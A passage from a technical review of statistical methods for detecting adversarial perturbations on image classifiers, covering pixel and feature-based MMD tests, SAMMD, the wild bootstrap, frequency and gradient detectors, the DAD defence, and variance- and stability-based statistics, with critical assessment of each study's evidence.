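Four years later, Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure with the pixel test that Grosse and colleagues had used. The test missed FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, CW and Square attacks on CIFAR-10 images. Gao and colleagues blame two faults for the missed attacks and a third for the test's unreliable results.

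One fault is that the general-purpose Gaussian kernel weights all regions of the data equally instead of emphasizing those where the two distributions differ. Another is that nobody had tuned the kernel's width.

To check these explanations, Gao and colleagues ran two more tests on pixels. One kept the Gaussian kernel but chose the width that maximised the test's estimated power. The other used a neural network to learn a kernel from the pixels. Both did much better than the untuned test against FGSM and Square, so the attacks had changed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images in ways that the original kernel was poor at detecting. However, Gao and colleagues chose each kernel using 500 clean images and 500 attacked ones, then tested it on other images from the same two sources. A defender who receives only a few dozen suspicious images cannot tune a kernel this way.

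The remaining fault is the assumption that attacked images are independent of each other. Gao and colleagues built two collections that violate this assumption, one by running FGSM on the classifier's training images and one by running Square four times on each photograph. A standard measure of dependence was about 2% higher than for clean images at a budget of 8/255, and 13% to 14% higher at 20/255. Such dependence makes an ordinary permutation test reject too often, even when both sets come from the same source. A rejection is therefore less reliable, but the dependence can't explain why the pixel test missed attacks.

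Gao and colleagues also found that attacks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, were easier to detect than attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Measures of frequency, gradient and texture

A tuned kernel can find a trace without showing what the trace is. Other researchers guess what attacks do to an image and design measurements to match. The most common guess is about frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like grain in a photograph. A wave's magnitude is how strongly it appears in the image.

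*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) trained a separate linear detector for each attack to tell clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked copies by their Fourier magnitudes. The AUROC was 99.7% on FGSM, 97.8% on BIM and 97.9% on PGD, all with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), but only 60.9% on DeepFool and 56.1% on CW, little better than guessing. Applying the Fourier transform to the inner layers of the image classifier instead of to the image, and using the position of each wave instead of its magnitude, raised the AUROC to 92.2% on DeepFool and 93.3% on CW.

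Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, went further with hand-made measures. They reduce each image to 51 numbers:

- Nine describe frequency, such as the share of the image's energy in the low, middle and high bands.
- Thirty-nine describe gradients, which here means changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They include the average size of these changes and a 36-part tally of the directions in which they run.
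- Two describe edges and texture: how much of the image consists of edges, and how strongly it responds on average to a set of striped filters.
- One is an MMD score for the distance between the image and a reference set of clean images.

A small classifier then labels the image clean or adversarial. Yang and colleagues trained three kinds on images from the FGSM, PGD and CW attacks and from DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images. They used 6,000 images for each of the four sources, half of them clean. When the training and test images came from the same source, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%.

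Accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6% on attacks absent from training. XGBoost, a set of decision trees, was the best of the three classifiers, with an average accuracy between 92.4% and 98.1% depending on the attack used for training. Its average AUROC never fell below 99.4%, which shows that the lost accuracy came from a misplaced threshold. For example, when trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet, XGBoost had an AUROC of 99.25% but an accuracy of 89.8%. It still scored adversarial images higher than clean ones almost every time, but the threshold learned from CW was wrong for DAmageNet. A defender facing a new attack has no labelled examples for correcting the threshold.

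Frequency and gradient measures contributed most to the verdicts, and dropping the 14 least useful numbers lowered performance by about five percentage points. Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that their measures can separate clean from adversarial images with a straight boundary. The proof constructs a new boundary for each clean image and its altered copy, so it doesn't show that one boundary works for all images, which is what a detector needs.

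### Training on attacks or only on clean images

FeatureLens and the detectors of Harder and colleagues learn from labelled examples of attacks, whereas a two-sample test with a fixed kernel does not need them. Training on attacks lets a detector give weight to the few measurements that matter and ignore the rest. A test given the direction of the shift had the same advantage in the previous section's worked example. However, the detector learns to recognise only the kinds of change in its training examples.

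A detector trained on one attack may still work on similar attacks. Harder and colleagues trained a detector on one of FGSM, BIM and PGD and tested it on another, and the AUROC stayed above 97%. All three attacks push many pixels towards the edge of the perturbation budget, so they leave similar patterns.

Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, show how badly a detector can transfer to a network it was not trained on. The attacker hides the attack in the weights of a network that enlarges images, rather than in the input image. The detector measures the energy in each of 256 frequency bands of the enlarged image. Trained on two such networks and tested on a third, an older design called SRCNN, it classified all of SRCNN's adversarial images as clean. The attack had greatly increased the energy at the highest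 frequencies in the first two networks, but had slightly reduced it at most of those frequencies in SRCNN. Adding SRCNN to the training data raised accuracy on its images from 50% to 86%. A detector that flagged any large departure from clean images would not have depended on whether the attack raised or lowered the energy.

A detector that uses only clean data has to treat every unusual image as suspect, because it has no information about which kinds come from attackers. But it lets the defender control the rate of false alarms. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, computes a single number, the energy of an image's gradients divided by the sum of its squared pixel values, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of clean images exceeds it. The method needs no training.

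Gao and colleagues use part of the incoming batch to choose the kernel, so their method needs a sample of the attack, but nobody has to label that sample as adversarial.

### Which perturbations leave a trace in the pixels

Corbino's experiment isolates the cause unusually well, though it uses only one photograph, of some peppers. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM multiplied the gradient score by 4.1 to 5.0 and PGD multiplied it by 1.9 to 2.2, depending on how finely the method computed the gradients. Corbino then added a smooth wave of the same maximum size to the photograph, and the score changed by at most 1%, so the detector responds to grain regardless of amplitude. The experiment doesn't measure how widely the score varies among clean images, and a clean picture of gravel might well score higher than an attacked one of a clear sky.

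CW and DeepFool make smaller changes, so they add less grain. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) say these changes also follow edges already in the picture. They report that a wavelet-based score, another way of measuring noise, had an AUROC of about 50% on both attacks, compared with 94% or more on FGSM.

The high accuracy of FeatureLens on CW, up to 99.7%, does not fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues' main text gives no perturbation sizes for FGSM, PGD or CW, and a CW attack that allows large changes would be much easier to detect. A difference in resizing or file format between the clean and attacked images would also produce such a score, even if the detector found no trace of the attack. Until someone repeats the experiment with known perturbation sizes, this result is weak evidence that pixel measures can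 detect CW in general.

Even when an attack spreads noise over the whole image, smaller changes are harder to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports results for two detectors that had no access to the classifier and were tested against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. With changes limited to 8/255, they missed 7% and 0% of the adversarial images. At 1/255, they missed 44% and 26%. Assuming an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, their other scores at 1/255 imply that they also flagged more than a third of the clean ones. Yang and colleagues saw the same trend with images altered to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. Detection accuracy was 86.8% at 16/255 and 98.2% with no limit on the change.

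An attacker can also avoid high frequencies. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that PGD exploits mostly high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. They also found that low-frequency changes can be invisible on larger images, contrary to the belief that such changes are always visible. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that leading ImageNet defences were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as classifiers with no defence, which suggests that the defences' apparent strength relied on attackers using high frequencies.

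Researchers still disagree about which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy. On CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues located the useful signal in the middle frequencies, while Maiya and colleagues point to the high ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) places the important changes in the finer detail of the low-frequency bands. The studies measure different things, so their findings may be compatible. A defender would be safer assuming that no single band covers every attack and every kind of image.

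Benign changes to an image also alter its pixel statistics. Grosse and colleagues found that mirroring clean digits raised the MMD slightly more than FGSM did at its smaller budget, and that blurring or subsampling them raised it more than any attack did. (They write that blur mainly affects the energy distance, but their figures show the opposite.) FeatureLens and the detectors of Harder and colleagues were trained only on clean and attacked images, so their accuracy gives little indication of how often they would wrongly flag a clean photograph that is noisy, blurred or heavily compressed.

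A pixel measure also cannot show whether an attack worked. Its value is the same whichever classifier receives the image, even one that the perturbation does not fool. Harder and colleagues computed their scores only on images for which the attack had succeeded.

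## Experiments comparing batch tests on pixels and on classifier features

Unlike a test on pixels, a test on features depends on one classifier. Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between their semantic-aware MMD test (SAMMD), which uses features, and tuned pixel tests.

### A kernel that combines features and pixels

SAMMD scores the similarity of two images x and y as

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀)·s(x, y) + ε₀]·q(x, y)

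Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the penultimate activations and q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. The constant ε₀ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε. Suppose ε₀ is 0.1 and two images have similar pixels, so that q is 0.9. If their features match, s is 1 and the score is 0.9. If their features are so far apart that s is 0, the score falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A kernel on features alone would also register that difference, but it would miss any shift that the features discard. The pixel term removes this blind spot. Multiplying out gives k = (1 − ε₀)·s·q + ε₀·q, and because the MMD² consists of averages of k, it splits the same way:

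MMD² = (1 − ε₀)·(MMD² with kernel s·q) + ε₀·(MMD² with kernel q)

Neither part can be negative, and the part from the pixel kernel q is zero only when the two image distributions are identical, so their sum is zero only then.

This guarantee applies to unlimited data. If ε₀ is 0.1, the total includes only a tenth of the pixel kernel's MMD², and an untuned Gaussian kernel on pixels missed all six attacks on CIFAR-10. With a batch of realistic size, the pixel term would probably not be enough to detect an attack when the features show no difference.

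### Tuning the kernel for power

The classifier stays fixed, so the kernel has only three adjustable numbers: ε₀ and the widths of the two Gaussian kernels. Gao and colleagues choose them to maximise test power. With n images in each set, and leaving out a constant that allows for dependence between images, they approximate the power as

power ≈ Φ( √n·MMD²/σ − r/(√n·σ) )

where σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies between samples when there is a shift, and r is the threshold that n times the estimate has to exceed. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so for large batches the best kernel is the one with the highest ratio MMD²/σ. Doubling this ratio does as much for the first term as using four times as many images. Maximising the MMD² alone would be a mistake, because a kernel can produce a large average gap that varies too much between batches to be reliable.

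The second term matters in small batches. Suppose the ratio is 0.1 and r/σ is 1. With 500 images, the two terms are 2.24 and 0.04, and the power is about 98.6%. With 10 images, both terms are 0.32, so they cancel and the power is 50%. The tuning ignores the second term, so it favours kernels that suit large batches.

To limit false alarms, SAMMD adjusts the three numbers on one part of both the reference set and the incoming images, then runs the test on the other part.

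Gao and colleagues had in mind a company that buys labelled images from outside annotators and fears that a competitor has planted adversarial ones. Needing 500 attacked images for tuning is realistic in that situation, since the company may hold thousands of images from one supplier.

### The wild bootstrap

Attacked images may depend on one another, in which case an ordinary permutation test rejects too often. Gao and colleagues built two dependent collections. One holds four altered versions of each photograph, so its images clearly depend on one another. They made the other from the classifier's training images, and its dependence is indirect, because training fits the weights to all those photographs together and the weights then determine every perturbation.

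Their remedy is the wild bootstrap, a method from the study of time series. It leaves every image in its own set and gives it a random weight W. It draws the weights one after another:

Wₜ = e^(−1/l)·Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l))·(a fresh standard normal number)

The method then subtracts each set's average weight from the weights in that set, multiplies every similarity k(x, y) by the weights of the two images, and recomputes the MMD². Repeating this many times gives the threshold, as in a permutation test.

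The subtraction makes the weights in a set sum to zero, so whatever the images in the set have in common, including any shift, cancels out and only chance variation remains. The number l controls how similar successive weights are. When neighbouring images are alike and have similar weights, their deviations reinforce each other, and the threshold rises to account for this.

With the wild bootstrap, the tuned pixel test's false alarms on both collections returned to about 5%.

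It is less clear why the correction worked. Gao and colleagues tried eight values of l between 0.1 and 20 and kept 0.2, because it brought the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. With l = 0.2, the correlation between successive weights is e^(−5), or 0.7%, so they are practically independent. With l = 20, it would be 95%. Clean images are independent, so tuning l on them gives no reason to pick a value that allows for dependence. The consistency proof also assumes that dependence fades as images get farther apart in the sequence. That makes sense for a time series, but four versions of one photograph may be anywhere in a batch.

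The direct evidence of dependence is also weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues measured dependence with a score called HSIC, which rose with the budget. But four versions of one photograph resemble each other most when the budget is small, so their dependence should be strongest there. The two collections also scored within 1% of each other at every budget, although their dependence had quite different causes. The formula includes each image's pairing with itself, which makes the score positive even for independent images and raises it when images lie farther apart. The score may therefore have reflected the size of the perturbations.

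### What SAMMD detected

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and on the house numbers of SVHN. They trained a Wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 training photographs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN they ran the attacks FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, CW and Square at budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. Each result is an average over 20 rounds of tuning, with 100 test batches in each round.

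On CIFAR-10, SAMMD had the highest power of the valid tests against each of the six attacks, at a budget of 8/255 with batches of 500 images. It also had the highest power at the other budgets and batch sizes, on the two dependent collections, with ResNet-34 in place of ResNet-18, and on SVHN. The same was true on Tiny-ImageNet, where the experiments included only PGD and AutoAttack.

They present the power only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. Zhou and colleagues give figures for a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. At that budget, SAMMD flagged 83% of batches of 50 PGD images but only 29% of batches of 10, and it did no better than chance when four fifths of a batch was clean.

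The usual CW attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but Gao and colleagues ran every attack except FGSM for at most 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget, under the same limit per pixel value. Their CW images were therefore more like PGD images, and detecting them doesn't show that SAMMD would detect the smallest possible changes.

They also kept only attacked images whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly. If they did not filter the clean reference images the same way, the attacked batches would contain fewer hard-to-classify photographs than the reference set, and a sensitive test could pick up that difference too. This effect is probably small compared with the effect of the attack.

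The appendix prints exact figures for false alarms and running time. The time covers one round of tuning and 100 tests on CIFAR-10.

| Test | What it compares | Clean batches flagged, SVHN | Clean batches flagged, Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | Classifier features and pixels | 5.3% | 4.9% | 12.5 s |
| MMD-D | Pixels and features learned from the tuning images | 3.7% | 4.6% | 47.3 s |
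| MMD-O | Pixels, tuned width | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.1 s |
| MMD-G | Pixels, fixed width | 1.5% | 4.7% | 1.2 s |
| C2ST-S | Accuracy of a classifier trained to separate the two sets | 4.3% | 5.2% | 160.8 s |
| C2ST-L | Average scores of such a classifier | 3.6% | 5.1% | 48.8 s |
| ME | Similarity to a few chosen points | 2.2% | 3.9% | 56.3 s |
| SCF | A few chosen frequencies of the distributions | 2.2% | 2.1% | 3.6 s |

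On SVHN, the two pixel tests with Gaussian kernels flagged fewer than 2% of clean batches, although the significance level was 5%. Thresholds this strict also make the tests catch fewer attacks, which may explain part of SAMMD's lead on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet, all three tests flagged clean batches at nearly the same rate, so this objection does not apply.

Tuning SAMMD's kernel took about as long as tuning a single Gaussian width on pixels, and a quarter as long as tuning MMD-D's kernel, because the classifier was already trained.

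### Whether the features explain the lead

SAMMD differs from the failed pixel test of Grosse and colleagues in its features, tuning and threshold, so its success may not be due to the features. To separate these causes, Gao and colleagues used the wild bootstrap in two rival tests, MMD-O and MMD-D, which already used the same tuning images as SAMMD. SAMMD still had higher power than both, so neither the tuning nor the bootstrap can explain its lead.

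The comparison with MMD-D is more informative because its kernel has the same form as SAMMD's, with a pixel term and a feature term, but takes its features from a network that learns during tuning. That network learns from about 1,000 images, while on CIFAR-10 the classifier behind SAMMD had already learned from 50,000 labelled photographs. The result agrees with what Kirchler and colleagues found, that a network's earlier training can help a two-sample test. A learned pixel kernel might close the gap if the defender had many more attacked images for tuning.

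Another variant, SAMMD-G, uses a Gaussian kernel of fixed width on the classifier features and needs no tuning. Its natural counterpart, MMD-G, uses such a kernel on the pixels. Gao and colleagues take the results of SAMMD-G as confirmation that the features matter in themselves. But distances between lists of 3,072 pixel values and distances between lists of 512 activations have different scales, so a width that is reasonable for one may be useless for the other. The width can matter a great deal, since tuning alone greatly improved the pixel test against FGSM and Square. The comparison with MMD-O and the wild bootstrap is therefore stronger evidence, because both tests in that comparison had tuned widths.

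None of these comparisons shows why the features help. They might help because the network learned to recognise the classes, because the attack targeted that network, or because any network condenses an image into fewer and more useful numbers. A test on the features of an untrained network would help distinguish these explanations.

Gao and colleagues support the first explanation with a t-SNE plot of the features. This method draws points from many dimensions on a flat page, keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The classes are scrambled in the plot, so the researchers conclude that the adversarial images have lost their semantic information.

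The plot does not prove that much, because its colours show each image's true class, which a two-sample test is not given. An attack that swapped the features of whales and turtles would swap their colours in the plot but leave the points in the same places. To support detection, the plot would have to show that the points for adversarial images lie in different places from those for clean images.

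Gao and colleagues computed the MMD between clean and adversarial images at five depths of ResNet-18 and found it larger in the last block of convolutional layers than in the earlier ones. This fits the idea that an attack's effect grows as the image passes through the network. They chose the layer just after this block, which averages the block's output into fewer numbers and still shows the difference well. But their own power criterion depends on the MMD relative to σ, so a layer with a smaller MMD and a much smaller σ would be the better choice. MMD values from layers of different sizes are also not on a common scale.

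Gao and colleagues also tested whether the features must come from the attacked network. They made PGD images with ResNet-18 and took features from ResNet-34, then did the reverse, varying the batch size from 10 to 100 images and the share of clean images. SAMMD still worked well, which they credit to adversarial images transferring from one network to another. This is useful because the defender may not know which model the attacker used. But it does not show that features from any good model would work, because the two networks have similar designs and learned from the same labelled photographs. Li and colleagues found little transfer between networks trained in different ways.

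### Two feature scores that flagged clean images

A test can use features from a classifier and still be invalid. Gao and colleagues also built MMD tests on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and Mahalanobis distance, two scores that single-image detectors compute from a classifier's activations. Both tests flagged clean batches far more often than the 5% level allows, so Gao and colleagues judged them invalid and left them out of the power comparisons.

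They explain that the tests mistake clean images for adversarial ones because the two scores are sensitive to any perturbation. This explanation is doubtful. Sensitivity helps a test detect a real difference, but it does not raise the false-alarm rate when both sets are independent draws from one source, because the threshold rises along with the statistic.

The high rate is more likely to come from a difference in how the scores treat the two sets. Mahalanobis scores, for instance, measure an image's distance from class averages estimated from training images. If one set includes images used to estimate those averages, its scores will be lower. The two clean sets may also have really differed, in which case a rejection is correct. The wild bootstrap is also only an approximation, unlike a permutation test on independent images, and may fit some scores badly. Whatever the cause, the result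 shows that these two tests were invalid as Gao and colleagues ran them, but not whether the scores would work in a properly calibrated test.

### Pixels, features and classifier outputs across many shifts

An earlier comparison, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), includes an untrained network as a control, which the SAMMD experiments lack. It studied how a deployed system could detect changes in its incoming data, whatever their cause. Using MNIST and CIFAR-10, the experiments simulated missing classes; random noise; rotated, moved and enlarged images; combinations of these changes; and adversarial images made with FGSM.

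They compared several ways of describing an image before testing it:

- the raw pixels;
- 32 principal components, the directions in which training images vary most (on CIFAR-10 these capture about 80% of the variation);
- 32 random weighted sums of pixels;
- 32 numbers from an autoencoder, a network designed to compress an image and rebuild it, in a trained and an untrained version;
- the ten class scores of a ResNet-18 classifier, scaled to sum to 1;
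- the classifier's predicted label alone.

They also trained a separate domain classifier to tell the incoming images from the reference images and tested whether it did better than guessing.

For most descriptions, the researchers ran two kinds of test. One was MMD with a Gaussian kernel whose width was the median distance between images. The other applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to each number in the description separately. To limit false alarms, they divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, at least one value must have a p-value below 0.0016% for the test to report a difference. With ten class scores, the limit is 0.5%.

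The table gives the share of shifts detected, averaged over all the simulated kinds, at different batch sizes.

| Description and test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, separate tests | 3% | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Pixels, MMD | 14% | 22% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Principal components, MMD | 15% | 33% | 38% | 55% | – |
| Random weighted sums, MMD | 12% | 23% | 31% | 54% | – |
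| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 40% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class scores, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Class scores, MMD | 16% | 25% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Predicted label | 3% | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

(Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on 10,000 images because its cost rises steeply with the size of the sets.)

Separate tests on class scores performed best at nearly every batch size. Their advantage over pixels was greatest in small batches and shrank to seven points at 10,000 images. This fits the theory that features help most when there are few images.

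Random weighted sums of pixels did no better than the pixels themselves, consistent with the worked example of random directions. The untrained autoencoder did much better than either, although its weights were also random. Some of the benefit of a network's features therefore comes from its structure, without any learning about classes. The same may be true of SAMMD, but no one has run this control for it.

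The choice of test mattered as much as the choice of description. With 50 images, separate tests on the class scores detected 47% of shifts, while MMD on the same scores detected 25%, hardly more than MMD on pixels. When a kernel weights every score equally, small random changes in the other scores can hide a large change in one. SAMMD's tuning may avoid some of this loss, but it would be useful to compare it with separate tests on the 512 activations.

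For FGSM, Rabanser and colleagues tabulate detection rates for two methods. Separate tests on the class scores detected the attack in 40% of cases with 50 images, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000. MMD on the untrained autoencoder detected it in 27% of cases with 50 images and 40% with 1,000. These rates pool batches in which 10%, 50% and 100% of the images were adversarial, so they are lower than they would be for fully adversarial batches. Each rate seems to come from about 30 runs (two datasets, three shares and five random splits), so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

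The two combinations also differ in which changes they detect best. With 1,000 images, the class scores detected FGSM in 83% of cases and the medium level of random noise in 23%, while the autoencoder detected them in 40% and 30%. The autoencoder did better on the strongest noise, detecting it in 100% of cases compared with 87% for the class scores. This is what the theory predicts if the classifier responds mainly to changes that affect its answer, though the attack and the noise were not matched in size.

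Shifts were harder to detect when fewer of the images were altered. In batches of 100, separate tests on the class scores detected 64% of all the shifts when every image was altered, 53% when half were, and 25% when a tenth were. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors of single outliers may work better when few images are altered.

They do not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Each description discards information, so it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the description unchanged. They guess that such shifts are very unlikely unless someone is trying to produce them, as an attacker may be. Class scores are especially vulnerable because they consist of only ten numbers.

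A test can be correct to reject a batch of clean images, which is relevant to the clean batches that the LID and Mahalanobis tests flagged. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the original training and test sets of MNIST, their method detected a shift. The cause was the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training set and is more open and centred in the test set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes).

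They also found a harmless shift using COIL-100, a collection of objects pictured from many angles. They used views from 0° to 175° as the reference and views from 180° to 355° as the new data. The test detected the change, but the classifier remained accurate. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest that the defender have a person label the incoming images that the domain classifier ranks as most unusual, then check the main classifier against those labels. This requires far fewer labels than measuring accuracy on the whole batch.

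### Sorting batches before classification

Discarding a flagged batch throws away any clean images in it. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *One Stone, Two Birds*, propose a defence called DAD that repairs the batch instead. They use SAMMD's kernel but tune it once, in advance, on clean images and adversarial images they generate themselves, so a defender doesn't need 500 images from the actual attacker. But the kernel is then fixed, whereas Gao and colleagues rely on retuning it for each new batch to protect against adaptive attackers.

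According to the preprint of the same work, *DDAD* (2025), DAD computes the MMD² between each batch of 100 images and a set of clean ones. If it is below a fixed threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise every image first passes through a denoiser, a network trained to remove perturbations. The denoiser is trained with the classifier's loss and the same tuned MMD, which measures how far the denoiser's output is from clean images.

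Zhang and colleagues motivate this with a bound on the classifier's error rate on adversarial images. That rate is at most the error rate on clean images plus the L1 distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 to 2. If a classifier errs on 5% of clean images and an attacker wants it to err on 65% of adversarial images, the distance must be at least 0.6. This makes the argument of Grosse and colleagues quantitative. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker who tries to hide by shrinking the difference will also cause fewer errors, and that this explains why such detectors resist adaptive attacks. This does not follow, because the bound concerns the L1 distance between distributions of images, while the detector measures an MMD with one particular kernel. An attacker can shrink that MMD and leave the L1 distance large.

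On CIFAR-10, DAD classified 94.2% of clean images correctly, and 67.5% of images from a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Applying the denoiser to every batch, without the MMD test, gave 85.1% on clean images and 71.8% under attack. The MMD test raises accuracy on clean images by about nine points by keeping them away from the denoiser, but lowers accuracy under attack by about four points. The test does not itself correct any adversarial image.

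Clean and attacked batches lay far apart on CIFAR-10, where every threshold from 0.05 to 1.00 gave the same accuracy on clean images and nearly the same accuracy under the PGD attack. The gap was narrow on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255. A threshold of 0.015 lowered accuracy on clean images by two points, apparently because the test sent some clean batches to the denoiser. Thresholds of 0.020 and 0.025 worked well, with 53.8% accuracy under attack. At 0.030, accuracy under attack dropped to 0.46% because attacked batches went straight to the classifier.

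Even the wide gap on CIFAR-10 may make DAD look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues call their attack adaptive because it takes the whole defence into account. But in their printed algorithm, each step moves the images in the direction that raises the sum of the MMD² and 0.01 times the classifier's loss. An attacker trying to escape detection would lower the MMD². If the code matches the printed algorithm, the attack made its own batches easier to detect, so neither the accuracy under attack nor the distance between clean and attacked batches shows how well DAD would work against an attacker who tries to hide.

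DAD gives one verdict for each batch of 100 images, which causes errors when a batch mixes clean and adversarial images. With 10% adversarial images in each batch, its accuracy over all the images was 91.2%. Accuracy fell to 81.8% with 30% and to 67.5% with 100%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the steep early fall to the test, which tends to classify a mostly clean batch as clean and so sends its adversarial images straight to the classifier. With more adversarial images, the test flags the batch, and the denoiser then degrades the clean images in it.

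DAD also needs large batches because its threshold is fixed. Its accuracy on clean images became stable only at batches of about 100 images. Small batches have more random variation, and a fixed threshold, unlike that of a permutation test, does not adjust for it, so a small clean batch can exceed the threshold by chance.

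## Experiments on the spread and stability of features

DAD needs about 100 images per batch, and SAMMD missed most batches of ten PGD images. Zhou and colleagues attribute this weakness to the MMD statistic, since SAMMD already uses a classifier's features and tunes its kernel. They argue that MMD mainly measures whether two sets of features have the same centre, while attacks often change how widely the features spread. When they plotted MMD against feature variance for many clean and adversarial batches, the adversarial batches had markedly higher variance, but the MMD values of the two groups overlapped.

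The "centre" here is an average in the kernel's space, which captures more than the ordinary average of the activations. MMD therefore responds to spread, but this effect is too weak to detect in small batches.

### Variance discrepancy

Their remedy is to measure the spread directly. Let f(x) be the features of image x and ℓ a Gaussian kernel on those features. The spread of the clean distribution P is

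V(P) = E[ℓ(f(x), f(x))] − E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))]

and the variance discrepancy, VD, is the squared difference between the two spreads:

VD = (V(P) − V(Q))²

A Gaussian kernel gives an image a similarity of 1 with itself, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images. V is near 0 when all the features nearly coincide and near 1 when they are far apart. Squaring the difference lets the test detect attacks that either reduce or increase the spread of the features.

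VD uses two of the three averages in MMD². If A is the average similarity within the reference set, B the average within the batch, and C the average between them, then MMD² is A + B − 2C and VD is (A − B)².

Suppose the reference set is {0, 1}, the batch is {−1, 2}, and the kernel is exp(−(a−b)²/2). Both sets average 0.5, but the batch is wider. A is 0.607, B is 0.011 and C is 0.371, so the MMD² estimate is −0.12, which does not indicate a difference. VD is (0.607 − 0.011)², or 0.36. The result reverses with the batch {2, 3} from the earlier example. The MMD² estimate is 0.77 and VD is zero, because the batch is shifted from the reference set but has the same width.

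VD simplifies an older statistic, the maximum variance discrepancy (MVD). *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (Makigusa, 2020) proposed MVD, which compares the full covariances of the two distributions in the kernel's space, meaning the spread in every direction and how the directions vary together. In simulations with lists of five numbers and 200 samples per set, an MVD test distinguished a normal distribution from a uniform one with the same mean and variance 80% of the time, compared with 40% for MMD. However, the test's threshold was approximate, and in one setting with 20 numbers per list the test flagged identical distributions as different 28% of the time.

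VD keeps only the total spread, a single number, which is easier to estimate from a few images. Zhou and colleagues compared VD and MVD on the same batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a permutation test for both. VD detected 96% of FGSM batches and MVD detected 52%. The rates were 60% and 46% on PGD, 100% and 95% on AutoAttack, and 45% and 43% on CW.

### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

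The other statistic measures how much an image's features move when someone adds random noise to its pixels. An attack pushes an image just across the boundary between two classes, so Zhou and colleagues expect its features to be less stable than those of a clean image. They make K noisy copies of each image x by adding Gaussian noise δ with a standard deviation of 1/255, compute the features of every copy, and summarise them in a covariance matrix:

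C(x) = 1/(K−1) · Σₖ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄)ᵀ

where f̄ is the average over the copies. The diagonal of this matrix shows how much each feature varies under noise, and the other entries show which features vary together. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, PCD, is the MMD² between the matrices of the reference images and those of the batch:

PCD = E[ρ(C(x), C(x′))] + E[ρ(C(y), C(y′))] − 2·E[ρ(C(x), C(y))]

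Here ρ is a kernel that measures the similarity of two matrices. PCD therefore still compares averages, but it averages a description of each image's stability instead of its features.

The extra forward passes make PCD slower than VD. With 200 copies per image and batches of 50, a PCD test took 0.12 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 seconds on ImageNet, while VD took about 0.016 seconds on either dataset. With batches of ten, cutting the copies to 100 left the power at 50%, but cutting them to 50 lowered it to 35%.

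Other work gives mixed support to the idea that adversarial images are unstable. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the idea to medical scans. Noise of a few per cent is small relative to the scan but large relative to the perturbation, so it should barely change the prediction for a clean scan but undo much of an attack. Earlier work on CLIP had found that small noise, of 1/255 or 4/255, moved the embeddings of adversarial images unusually little, and that only larger noise moved them substantially. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that this false stability separates adversarial images from clean ones poorly, and instead compares the effects of noise at 4/255 and 32/255.

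PCD requires adversarial and clean images to differ in stability at the one noise level the defender has chosen. The adversarial images can be more or less stable, since ρ reflects a difference in either direction.

### Combining the two statistics

USAD puts VD and PCD into one test. A simple sum would let whichever statistic has the larger scale dominate, and would count the same evidence twice if the two tend to rise together. Zhou and colleagues instead compute

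T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t, with t = (VD, PCD)

The matrix S holds the variances of the two statistics and their covariance when there is no attack. They estimate it by repeatedly drawing two sets of clean images and computing both statistics. If a and b are VD and PCD in units of their own standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them, this works out as

T = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

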